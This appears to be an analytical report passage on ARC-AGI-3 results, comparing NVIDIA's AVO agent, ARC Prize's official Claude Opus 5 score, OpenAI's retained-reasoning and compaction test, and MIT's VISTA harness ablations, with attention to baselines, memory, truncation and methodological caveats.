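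AVO's lead over VISTA is small and should be interpreted with some caution. NVIDIA compared AVO's total with 7,542 actions, VISTA's total at the time. In their October paper, Han and colleagues report 7,302, which reduces AVO's advantage from 12% to 9%. If the new figure comes from a new run, two runs of VISTA differed by about 3%, which gives a rough idea of how much these totals vary by chance.

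A gap of 9% is larger than that, but it is only 678 actions, or about 27 per game. One or two games in which VISTA got stuck could account for all of it. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether its total includes resets, so the two teams may have counted differently. AVO may well need fewer actions than VISTA, but one total from each system is weak evidence for that.

### The trial with GPT-5.6 Sol

NVIDIA also ran AVO with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on what it calls a challenging subset of the games. On matched levels, Sol took less time than Opus 5 in several cases, while Opus 5 used fewer actions. NVIDIA describes these findings as preliminary and gives no figures for them. It doesn't name the games or say how many levels Sol completed.

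A comparison on matched levels presumably leaves out any level that only one of the models solved. It can therefore show which model is quicker or more economical when both succeed, but not which succeeds more often. Results with VISTA suggest that the difference in success rate may be small. Han and colleagues report that both models completed all 25 games with it, and that Opus 5 scored 100.00 and Sol 99.00.

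Banwait mixes up the two experiments in a table of competing systems, listing AVO's score of 100 under "Opus 5 / GPT-5.6", although the full run used Opus 5 alone.

### NVIDIA's own caveats

In the subtitle of its post, NVIDIA says the project raises Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% is ARC Prize's result for the model at high reasoning effort. Later in the post, NVIDIA acknowledges that its own run used a different reasoning setting, a very different agent and a different evaluation setup, and says the difference between the scores does not directly measure AVO's contribution. NVIDIA is right about this, so the subtitle's claim has little support.

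NVIDIA also cautions that the comparison with VISTA is not a controlled ablation, because the two systems differ in the agent that runs the model, the frame format, the memory and the handling of long conversations. The comparison therefore can't show how much AVO's memory or supervisor contributed to the lower action count.

The result also covers only the public set. NVIDIA says in an editor's note that it reworded the post to distinguish that set more precisely from the semi-private and private competition sets. It probably did so on the day of publication, since the page's latest edit is timestamped about eight hours after release. The headline still reads "100% on ARC-AGI-3" without mentioning the public set.

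### What NVIDIA has not published

**Reasoning effort.** Opus 5 has five effort settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. NVIDIA says only that it used a different setting from ARC Prize, which used high. AVO probably ran at xhigh or max, since VISTA and Tycho both ran Opus 5 at xhigh, but NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

The 100.00 could come from a single pass through the games or from the best of several attempts at each. Taking the best attempts can raise a score substantially. Banwait's agent averaged 59.4% on the public games in a single pass and 72.5% when Banwait took the best result for each game across runs. A stronger agent has less to gain from repeated attempts, and AVO would still have had to solve every game fully at least once, but a best-of-several score would not show that it can do so reliably.

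AVO's memory is supposed to carry understanding forward. If the agent began a game with notes from an earlier attempt at it, the count of 6,624 would leave out some of the moves it took to learn the rules. NVIDIA says the agent had to infer the effects of its actions through interaction, which suggests that it began each game with an empty memory, but NVIDIA doesn't describe the procedure.

NVIDIA also doesn't explain how it kept the agent away from the games' source code, which ARC Prize's toolkit downloads. Nothing in NVIDIA's account suggests that AVO read the code. A replay would help show whether it did, since an agent that has to discover the rules usually makes some exploratory moves.

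ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a cost for nearly every agent, but NVIDIA gives no figure for AVO. Tycho's 100% score cost $2,986, while an agent called Retrodict reached 99.9% for $654. AVO's text grids probably made its run expensive. When Han and colleagues replaced VISTA's pictures with text grids, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the score stayed about the same but average token use rose from 30.7 million to 71.9 million per game. At that rate, 25 games would take about 1.8 billion tokens. AVO uses a different model and manages memory differently, so its total could be much higher or lower.

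NVIDIA says it used ARC Prize's official scorecard but does not appear to have published the one for this run. *Memento 3* (2026), a paper about another agent that reaches 100 on all 25 games, took each game's score, actions and completed levels for five rival systems from their public scorecards so that it could count them all in the same way. One of the five was NOOA, a separate NVIDIA agent, which scored 85.1% at a cost of $332. With AVO's scorecard, outsiders could make the same comparison and see whether its lead over VISTA is spread across the games or comes from one or two of them.

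These gaps seem to have remained. Strands Agents, writing after NVIDIA, names public code as a key difference between its system and AVO. In November 2026, Banwait still listed AVO's 100% score as self-reported and not independently certified. By early December, there were apparently no further AVO results on ARC-AGI-3 and no public comment from ARC Prize on the run.

AVO was not on ARC Prize's community leaderboard on 25 November. The newest entry then dated from 29 July, and VISTA was also missing, so there is no reason to think ARC Prize had rejected AVO. However, entries must be reproducible, which would be hard to establish without the code.

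A place on that leaderboard would not make the score official, because ARC Prize verifies only scores from its hidden test set. The prize competition runs agents on hidden games, but AVO could not enter it with Opus 5, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Banwait explains that competitors must submit open-source software and model weights that run on a single GPU, without a network connection, and finish within nine hours. To test this version of AVO on unseen games, NVIDIA would need a special arrangement with ARC Prize or a new set of games from someone else.

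## ARC Prize's 30% score for Claude Opus 5

The 30% in NVIDIA's subtitle is the score ARC Prize published for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. The score was nearly four times the previous official record.

### What ARC Prize tested

ARC Prize ran Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, the model's default. It also tested the max setting on the two older benchmarks, but had too little time before the release to do the same on ARC-AGI-3. With the max setting, the model might have scored higher than 30.16% in the same harness.

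The official harness gave the model no tools, although *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a company could run tools on its own servers, where ARC Prize can't see them. ARC Prize had reworded its short prompt on 1 June because OpenAI's and Google's models tended to reply with only an action (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The new wording more explicitly invited them to write down their thinking.

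Several limits could end a game early. The action limit was five times the human number per level, and Han and colleagues also report a time limit of 12 hours. After the test of Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000, ARC Prize announced a maximum cost per game for later tests but did not give the amount.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 identifies the set of games behind the 30.16% score as the semi-private set. ARC Prize's results page doesn't name the set, but it lists the score under "Verified scores", a label that ARC Prize reserves for its hidden test set.

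| | ARC Prize, 24 July 2026 | NVIDIA, 21 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.16% | 100.00% |
| Games | 55 semi-private games | 25 public games |
| Harness | Minimal program | AVO, with a supervisor and an interface based partly on VISTA |
| Observation | 64-by-64 text grid, up to seven frames per action | 64-by-64 text grid |
| Memory | About 175,000 tokens; the oldest turns drop out | Persistent memory that outlasts the context window |
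| Tools | None | Tools for playing the games; no full list published |
| Reasoning effort | High | A different setting, not named |
| Action limit | Five times the human number per level | Not published |
| Who ran it | ARC Prize | NVIDIA |

Both tests presented the board as text, so the format of the frames probably explains little of the gap.

### The same model on the public games

ARC Prize also ran Opus 5 on the 25 public games and published a score for each. Han and colleagues calculated the average, which is 40.68%. This is a better baseline for AVO because it comes from the games that AVO played. It divides the gap of about 70 points in two:

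40.68 − 30.16 = 10.52 points (same harness, different games)

100.00 − 40.68 = 59.32 points (same games, different harness, effort and limits)

The choice of games made a difference of 10.52 points in the official harness. The difference could be larger or smaller for AVO, which nobody has reported testing on the semi-private games. For example, it would be 40 points if AVO scored 60% on those games, and zero if it scored 100%.

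Two other models also did better on the public games in the official harness:

| Model | Public games | Semi-private games | Semi-private score as a share of the public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | 30.2% | 74% |

All three results support ARC Prize's original view that the public games are easier. ARC Prize gave this as the reason for the gap in Opus 4.8's scores.

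In the official harness, Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that models had solved six public games in total by then, so Opus 5 completed either five or six. Six perfect games would be worth 24 points. At least 16 of its 40.68 points must therefore have come from games it didn't finish, where it must have averaged about 22% or more. For comparison, an agent that finishes three levels of a six-level game can score at most 29%.

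AVO's advantage must have come mostly from these unfinished games. Opus 5 had already done well on the games it completed, and The Decoder reports that four of the five new ones were at or above human level. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 cleared the eight levels of the public game ar25 in 294 actions, against a human reference of 748. With VISTA's much richer harness, the same model needed 256.

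### What could explain the other 59 points

NVIDIA has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the harness from those of reasoning effort, action limits and chance. Tests of other models give a rough idea of how much some of these factors might matter.

Higher effort probably helped AVO, assuming that NVIDIA used xhigh or max. On the older puzzles, going from high to max only raised Opus 5's score from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and left it at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. But those scores were already near the top, and a long game gives a model more chances to benefit from careful thought. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* offers a closer comparison. With a minimal harness, GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 4.5 points higher on the semi-private games at xhigh than at high, and 7.9 points higher at max than at high.

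Looser limits may also have helped. When Han and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with pictures instead of text, under ARC Prize's limits, many runs stopped before the game was finished. They then allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, and the score rose from 47.32% to 51.66%.

If Opus 5 benefited by similar amounts and the effects added up, effort and limits would account for about 9 to 12 of the 59 points, and most of the rest would come from the harness. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different models and the effects may not add up. For example, a model that forgets what it has learned wastes moves and hits an action limit sooner, so better memory could make the limit matter less.

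It's harder to estimate the role of chance. Han and colleagues ran the full VISTA system three times with GPT-5.6 Sol and got 98.90%, 99.00% and 99.23%, but scores that close to the maximum have little room to vary. The score of a model that finishes only some of the games could vary much more, since figuring out a single public game early can raise it by up to four points. ARC Prize published one score for Opus 5 and no estimate of how much it would change in another run.

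NVIDIA could narrow this down by running AVO on the public games at high effort and under ARC Prize's limits. Apart from chance variation, the difference between that score and 40.68% would be AVO's contribution.

### Official scores from March to July 2026

The official scores show how much a better model can achieve without a better harness. At the March launch, no model scored above 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next two models did no better. All the scores below are for the semi-private games.

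| Date | Model | Effort, where given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | – | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | High | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | 0.50% |
| Before June | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0.18% |
| Before June | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | High | 1.52% |
| By 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | High | 30.16% |

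ARC Prize changed the prompt in June but did not retest the six earlier models. It estimated that retesting them would cost $40,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and that people disagreed about whether ARC Prize's way of connecting to OpenAI's models put them at a disadvantage against Claude.

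Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give the fairest comparison, because they come from the same company and ARC Prize tested both at high effort on the same games. The score rose by almost 29 points in less than eight weeks. On the public games, it rose from 4.9% to 40.7%, or about 36 points.

So the model accounts for a large part of the progress on the public games, even though AVO's run added another 59 points. NVIDIA has not reported a run of AVO with Opus 4.8, which would show how much the agent depends on the stronger model.

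The record did not last long. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026.

### Why Opus 5 did so much better

ARC Prize attributes the jump to stronger logical reasoning, which in its view let the model explore, plan and act more independently in unfamiliar games. One example is ar25, a game in which pieces move as mirror images of one another. Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to finish the first level and never got past the second. Opus 4.8 worked out the reflection rule by frame 5 and cleared the first level in 24 actions, and Opus 5 finished the whole game.

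Anthropic's system card includes an account of that last run, written by a language model that ARC Prize used to review the transcript. By the second level, Opus 5 had written the reflection as a simple equation. By the eighth, it had extended the equation to two dimensions, divided 60 targets among mirrored quadrants, and calculated where every piece should go before moving any of them. On one level it spent some time on elaborate, unchecked theories, then abruptly corrected itself.

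This describes what the model did better but doesn't explain why. Such reviews also involve some interpretation. In one analysis, ARC Prize credited Opus 4.7 with correctly reading the mirrored movement at step 4 of ar25, but in a later one it wrote that the same model never put the rule into words.

Anthropic has not explained the gain. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says only that the score is three times that of the next-best model, while the system card says it is roughly four times the previous best on the official leaderboard. The second figure matches the official scores, since 30.16 is 3.9 times 7.78. The lead may have been smaller than either figure suggests. The Decoder cites ARC Prize as saying that Anthropic's own Fable-class models had reached around 20%. If so, Anthropic's models also improved less suddenly than the step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests.

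The Decoder suggests training on similar puzzles as another possible cause. Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public. Anthropic could have had people label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in such puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules. This is conjecture, and The Decoder says it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the actual games.

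Some evidence for this comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre.

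Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The first puzzle may not have tested novelty, and a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less.

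In the official results, Opus 5 kept 74% of its public score on the unpublished games, a larger share than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score should have fallen sharply if it had done well mainly by remembering the 25 public games, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause. Training on similar games is still possible and could help on both sets, and the smaller gain on Witness gives some reason to suspect it. Both explanations could be partly right, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without details of Anthropic's training data.

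### How NVIDIA and others presented the scores

Some accounts of the 30% score left out the conditions behind it. Anthropic's system card gives the set of games and the reasoning effort, but its launch announcement omits both. The Decoder explained in July that official scores exclude specially built harnesses, and said Opus 5 would probably do better inside Claude Code. However, it did not say that the 30.2% came from unpublished games, and it then discussed results on the 25 public ones, so a reader could easily assume that both results came from the same set.

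Official scores depend on the official harness as well as the language model. But The Decoder described them as counting only the model's own performance, and NVIDIA's phrase "model baseline" gives a similar impression.

After its caveat about the two scores, NVIDIA draws only the more modest conclusion, which the scores support, that testing a model doesn't show how a complete agent will perform.

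Even so, NVIDIA's caveat doesn't say that the 30% is a score on the semi-private set. It mentions a different "evaluation setup" and says that AVO's score is not a semi-private result, but readers have to know ARC Prize's testing rules to realise that the two scores come from different games. NVIDIA could have avoided the problem by using the scores on the public games that ARC Prize had already released, which would have made the starting point about 41%.

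Han and colleagues did use that figure. They write in their abstract that VISTA improves Opus 5's score from 40.68 to 100.00, which at least compares results on the same games. But they ran the model at xhigh effort, while ARC Prize ran it at high. They show this difference in their results table but not alongside the claim.

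## OpenAI's test of two memory settings

On 29 July 2026, five days after ARC Prize published its score for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two memory settings switched on. With the settings on, the model also used about a sixth as many output tokens, including reasoning tokens.

The first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation. The second, compaction, replaces the conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long. OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, and neither is specific to games.

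In the game that OpenAI chose for its video, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. With the two settings, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI doesn't give scores for the other games or say how many runs it made. But a single game can add at most four points, so one or two lucky games can't explain a gain of 25 points.

The Decoder wrote that Sol had beaten Opus 5, comparing Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Opus 5 had scored 40.68% on the public games in the official harness, so it was slightly ahead of Sol even without OpenAI's settings.

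### Discarded reasoning

In each turn, GPT-5.6 Sol first reasons privately and then writes a visible reply. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, but the official harness kept only the replies. A turn went like this:

1. The harness sent the model the recent frames and its own earlier replies.
2. The model worked out what the objects were, what the actions did and what the goal might be.
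3. It replied with a move and perhaps a short note.
4. The harness played the move, saved the reply and discarded the reasoning.
5. On the next turn, the model could see what it had done but not why, so it had to interpret the game again.

If the model had planned five moves to bring a piece to a target, the record after the first move might contain only the name of that action. The model would have to work out the other four again and might arrive at a different plan.

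When OpenAI retained the reasoning, Sol spent less time thinking before each move, followed more coherent strategies and learned more as a game went on. Developers using OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, can retain the reasoning by sending the previous response's ID with each new request.

The official harness let the model keep conclusions by writing notes in its replies. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) quotes the prompt's September wording: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". However, OpenAI found that Sol's notes were brief.

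Before OpenAI's test, ARC Prize had blamed similar failures on the model. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but didn't settle on it. In the mirror game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the reflection but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI says it looked at Sol's attempts because of this analysis.

Discarded reasoning could cause this kind of drifting, since a model that can't see why it rejected Tetris may well consider it again. That may not be why GPT-5.5 drifted, because ARC Prize based its analysis on special runs that encouraged the model to describe its thinking, which may have left more of it in the visible replies. OpenAI has not published a score for GPT-5.5 with the two settings.

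### Rolling truncation

The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character for each of a frame's 4,096 cells, the limit allows

175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42.7

or 42 complete frames, and fewer once the model's replies take up space. A model playing at the human pace of about 94 actions per level would start to lose the beginning of an average level before it was halfway through.

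The window covers far fewer turns in games with animations, because the official harness keeps up to seven frames per action. Seven frames take up 28,672 characters, so only about six such turns would fit.

Han and colleagues give the limit as 175,000 tokens, but the unit is almost certainly characters. OpenAI gives it in characters, as does Lencevicius, who ran the 21 September version of ARC Prize's public code. OpenAI's models read the grids at about one token per character, so the difference is small for them. OpenAI set its own limit at 175,000 tokens, which left about the same room for frames, so a larger window doesn't explain the gain.

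The two faults also made each other worse. A note in an early reply disappeared along with that reply, unless the model kept copying it into later ones. If OpenAI had retained the reasoning without also switching on compaction, the reasoning would have filled the window faster and pushed out old frames sooner.

OpenAI adds that truncation leaves the window nearly full for much of a game, which can slightly impair a model. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of discovery in games, similarly mentions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to play worse as the conversation grew. Neither source measures the effect separately.

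The harm from truncation depends on whether the model can find the lost information again. Lencevicius tested this with short artificial tasks in which a model was shown a fact early on and later needed it to choose among ten options. With the full history, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in all 200 cases. When the fact had dropped out of the window, it chose correctly in only 15 of 200 cases, or 7.5%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. When it was allowed to look the fact up again, it chose correctly every time but needed extra steps.

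Inviting the model to take notes raised the 7.5% to only 28.5%. In most cases the notes didn't contain the fact, but whenever they did, the model used it. This suggests the model had trouble telling in advance what it would need.

An ARC-AGI-3 player can often recover a forgotten rule by repeating an experiment, but every repeated move counts against the score. Truncation may also raise the cost of a run. AI companies charge less for the opening part of a request if it matches the opening of an earlier request, and dropping the oldest turns breaks the match. In Lencevicius's tests with GPT-6 Luna, truncation used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than the full history but cost about three to four times as much.

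### Which setting mattered more?

OpenAI published only the combined effect of its two settings. Lencevicius tried to separate their effects with another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by changing ARC Prize's September harness one step at a time on four public games.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.24 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.08 |
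| Summarised | No | No | 36.32 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.83 |

Replacing truncation with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the first row and the last, although the model never saw its earlier reasoning. When the model was not invited to take notes, its score fell by 27 points, and retaining its reasoning then raised the score by 36. Notes and retained reasoning may partly replace each other, since both carry the model's conclusions forward.

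These figures are rough because each rests on a single counted run per game. Two runs of ft09 in the first set-up scored 58.17 and 18.11. Counting a different run of the same game would raise the third row from 36.32 to 49.67. Lencevicius also chose games in which ARC Prize's published results already showed a large gap. He did not test retained reasoning together with truncation.

The benefit of summaries is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment doesn't show which setting matters more, least of all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better memory also wasn't always enough. Even with summaries and retained reasoning, Gemini scored only 14.29 on r11l, a game that all ten human testers solved.

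### The argument over a plain harness

ARC Prize used one plain harness so that scores would reflect differences between the models. It also believed that the interface's format did not limit the models' performance. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in early experiments, a model could solve a game through that interface if people supplied the right strategy.

That doesn't show how much the interface matters to a model that has to find the strategy itself. OpenAI's test is better evidence, because Sol's score nearly tripled even though OpenAI gave it no strategy.

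OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that the official harness used settings unlike those in OpenAI's own products. It recommends comparing models with evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction. It also says that dropping reasoning had lowered its models' scores on at least one earlier public benchmark. OpenAI would benefit from this advice, which would improve its results and steer developers to its newer interface.

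ARC Prize first defended its standardised approach, which excludes settings specific to one company. The Decoder reports that Chollet then said general settings were acceptable if they had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every user of the interface. Harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed.

Chollet said ARC Prize had talked with OpenAI at length about testing its models, especially about compaction. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as an admission that the original test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet doesn't seem to have said so outright, but by his rule OpenAI's two settings were acceptable.

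ARC Prize now also reports scores with each company's own memory features, but it still says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the common harness, where the model has to decide what to write down.

This argument has some merit, because note-taking is a useful ability and some models are much better at it than others. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes that recorded objects, the positions of controls and the remaining steps of a plan in a few symbols. A harness that preserved everything automatically would make this skill less important.

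But the comparison with people, which is central to ARC-AGI-3, supports OpenAI's position. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A model in the official harness had an exact record of recent frames, which no person has, but lost every thought it had not written down. A low score could therefore mean either that the model couldn't work out the game or that it did but lost its reasoning because it hadn't written it down.

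A plain harness can still preserve reasoning between turns. The basic harness in *DiG-bench* adds no special tools or strategies, but it uses each company's own method of preserving reasoning. But conditions can differ between models, because the harness drops the oldest steps if a game outgrows the context window. This happened to GPT-5.5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, but never to Opus 5, which had a million.

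OpenAI has the stronger case on retained reasoning, because keeping it gives the model no help with the games. Its broader recommendation is harder to accept as a general rule. If every company could choose the settings for its own models, some would probably pick ones that suited the benchmark, and ARC Prize would need something like Chollet's distinction to exclude those settings.

### How much of AVO's gain could be memory?

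AVO's persistent memory addresses the same two weaknesses. Some of the 59-point gap between Opus 5's official score on the public games and AVO's 100% therefore probably comes from continuity that ordinary memory settings can also provide.

The size of that share is uncertain. Opus 5 started at 40.68%, so its score couldn't triple. If it gained the same 25 points as Sol, it would reach about 66%. But it may have had less to gain, because it already did well in the official harness. The interface that ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models may also have lacked features available for Claude, according to The Decoder. If Opus 5 kept its reasoning in the July test, truncation was the only problem left for AVO's memory to fix.

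NVIDIA could have measured this by running Opus 5 on the public games with general memory settings and nothing else. The resulting score would also have been a fairer baseline for AVO than one from a harness that dropped old turns.

With only OpenAI's two memory settings, Sol fell almost 62 points short of a perfect score, even at max effort. The same model scored 99.00 on the same games with VISTA, so most of its improvement over the official harness came from something other than those settings.

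## MIT's VISTA and the effect of each harness component

VISTA, the agent whose design NVIDIA followed, gives a model much more help than OpenAI's two memory settings do. Han and colleagues added VISTA's parts one at a time and measured how the score changed. NVIDIA has not done this for AVO on these games.

### A harness for looking again

A model that accepts images usually encodes each picture once and then reasons from that encoding. Han and colleagues see this as a problem in long games, because the encoding may leave out details and the model can't predict which ones it will need fifty moves later. By then the software may have dropped the picture or replaced it with a written summary.

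VISTA therefore saves every frame in its original form outside the model, including the in-between frames of animations. Each frame has a turn number and a frame number, and the model can retrieve it later no matter what has happened to the conversation.

An inspection tool lets the model retrieve one or more saved frames, crop them and enlarge any part. With each request, the model must state the question it is using the frames to answer. A second tool reads exact colour values from a chosen region, and a third lists past actions and their results. The model also keeps notes in two files. GUIDE.md holds what it has worked out about the game, and WORKING.md is a scratchpad for the current level.

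Han and colleagues give two examples of how a model used these tools. After a board reset, it retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns in a single request and pieced together a map from them. In another case, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had the purple marker that showed which way the block was facing.

The harness contains no model of its own, so it has nothing like AVO's supervisor. It carries out requests, returns the results and reports errors. For the runs with Claude Opus 5, Han and colleagues switched off the tools built into Claude Code. The model had no command line and no direct access to files, so it couldn't write a simulation of a game or look up the game's source code.

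### One turn and one restart

The game bp35 shows how a turn works. The player is pulled upwards and can be killed by purple spikes. It can move left or right, and can remove certain blocks by clicking on them.

1. The model receives a picture of the board and the list of available actions.
2. If it wants to, it rereads its notes, enlarges part of the board or looks up earlier frames.
3. It reasons in ordinary language, chooses a move and writes down what it expects to see.
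4. It calls the play tool with one action, such as a click on a particular cell.
5. A control program makes the move, saves every frame that comes back and shows the model the last one. It accepts no further move until the model has received this result.
6. The model describes what changed, including anything it didn't expect, and updates its notes if necessary.

By turn 73, the model had confirmed in this way that clicking an X turned it into an orange block and clicking the block turned it back. It concluded that it could build ceilings to keep the player from rising into the spikes.

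When the context window is nearly full, the control program pauses normal play until the model has saved what it needs to continue. The model writes a short handover note in WORKING.md and can also revise GUIDE.md. It then resumes with an empty context window, and the harness loads both files, the action history and the current frame into it.

Unlike with ordinary compaction, the model can check a doubtful note against the original frames, but it still loses any earlier reasoning it didn't write down. WORKING.md survives restarts and resets but is cleared at the start of each level, while GUIDE.md lasts for the whole game.

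### What the prompt adds

Han and colleagues use the same six-sentence prompt for all 25 games, with no rules or hints about any particular game. It begins "Complete the game with as few game actions as possible." They then instruct the model to build a "compact, revisable model of the game" and change it as new evidence comes in. The model should say what it expects to see before each move and list all the visible changes afterwards. The last sentence explains the two files.

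The instruction to save actions gave VISTA an advantage in the usual comparisons with models in ARC Prize's own harness and with human testers, because ARC Prize gave neither group such an instruction. Some of VISTA's saving in actions may therefore come from that one sentence. Han and colleagues don't report a run without it.

The advice to predict each result and then check it is more general and would suit almost any unfamiliar environment. Han and colleagues used nearly the same wording for the browser games they also tested VISTA on.

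### Results with two models

VISTA with Opus 5 took 7,302 actions, 57.4% fewer than the human reference. GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored 99.00 in the main run and averaged 99.04 over three runs.

In the main run, Sol lost its one point on ls20. It finished that game in 1,135 actions, compared with a human reference of 776, and scored 75.03. It scored 100.00 on the other 24 games. Opus 5 finished ls20 in 458 actions.

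Sol used fewer actions than Opus 5 on six games but 25% more in total. This agrees with NVIDIA's preliminary finding that Opus 5 used fewer actions than Sol inside AVO.

Opus 5 used 80% fewer actions than the human reference on the game m0r0 but only 20% fewer on bp35. VISTA used 1,008 actions on lf52, almost a seventh of its total, so a better run on that game could account for a good part of AVO's lead.

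### Adding one part at a time

For the ablation, Han and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort in six versions of the harness. Each version in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last column gives the share of the remaining gap to a score of 100 that each change closed.

| Change | Score | Gain | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness, but with images instead of text grids | 47.32 | – | – |
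| Higher limits: 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game | 51.66 | 4.34 | 8% |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82 | 14.16 | 29% |
| Two note files and advice on modelling the game | 70.05 | 4.23 | 12% |
| Frame memory and inspection | 94.10 | 24.05 | 80% |
| Exact pixel readout | 99.00 | 4.90 | 83% |

Han and colleagues ran all six versions through Codex on a subscription, so those scores are comparable with one another. The official score of 13.33% comes from the same model on the same games, but it doesn't belong at the top of this table because ARC Prize ran Sol through OpenAI's API. The step from 13.33% to 47.32% therefore combines the switch to images with a different way of running the model.

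Han and colleagues acknowledge this and call the official score an external reference. But they also write that the result with images demonstrates the importance of visual observations. The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong without a run that uses text grids in the official harness through Codex, and they don't report one.

Their explanation for the jump is plausible, though, and involves memory as much as vision. A picture takes up about 308 tokens, less than a tenth of what a text grid needs, so a 175,000-token window could hold up to 568 pictures instead of about 42 grids. A harness that drops its oldest turns therefore keeps far more of the history when it uses pictures.

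This may also be why the continuous conversation added only 14 points, compared with the 25 that Sol gained from OpenAI's settings. OpenAI started from text grids, so there was more forgetting to fix. The two changes are similar, but Han and colleagues also let the model make several moves within one conversation, whereas the official harness sends a new request with the history for every move.

The 24-point gain from frame memory and inspection is the largest in the table, but it can't all be credited to memory. The same step also let the model enlarge parts of a picture and stopped automatically sending it up to seven frames per action. Instead, the model received only the final frame and had to request the others. The gain could come from memory, the ability to enlarge images, a less cluttered context window, or some mixture of these.

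A test that required no memory of earlier steps suggests that part of the gain comes from seeing better. Han and colleagues tested Sol on 39 puzzles from BabyVision, a benchmark of still pictures. The puzzles required tracing lines or finding a way through a maze. Sol's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 63.2% when it could enlarge regions and read pixels. People scored 92.3%.

Han and colleagues report repeat runs only for the finished system. The gains from higher limits and from notes are about as large as a single game can produce, so either could be mostly luck. A gain of 24 points is much less likely to be mostly luck.

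Results from another model also suggest that the inspection and pixel tools help. GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (one that anyone can download and run), scored 66.93 with the full harness. It scored lower when Han and colleagues removed only those tools, and also when it ran in the official harness. Here they removed the tools from a finished system instead of adding them to a partial one.

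### Why the order matters

The gain from adding a component depends on what the harness already contains. For example, a hypothetical basic harness scores 50 on its own, 65 with either notes or compaction alone, and 70 with both. Whichever component the researchers add first will appear to be worth 15 points and the other only 5, although the two are equally useful.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about removing components. If a search tool helps only when a summarizer shortens its results, removing the tool shows how much it helps with the summarizer present, but not how much it helps alone. To separate the effects of the two components, a researcher has to test four versions: neither component, each one alone, and both. Fully separating the effects of five components would take 32 versions, and Han and colleagues ran six.

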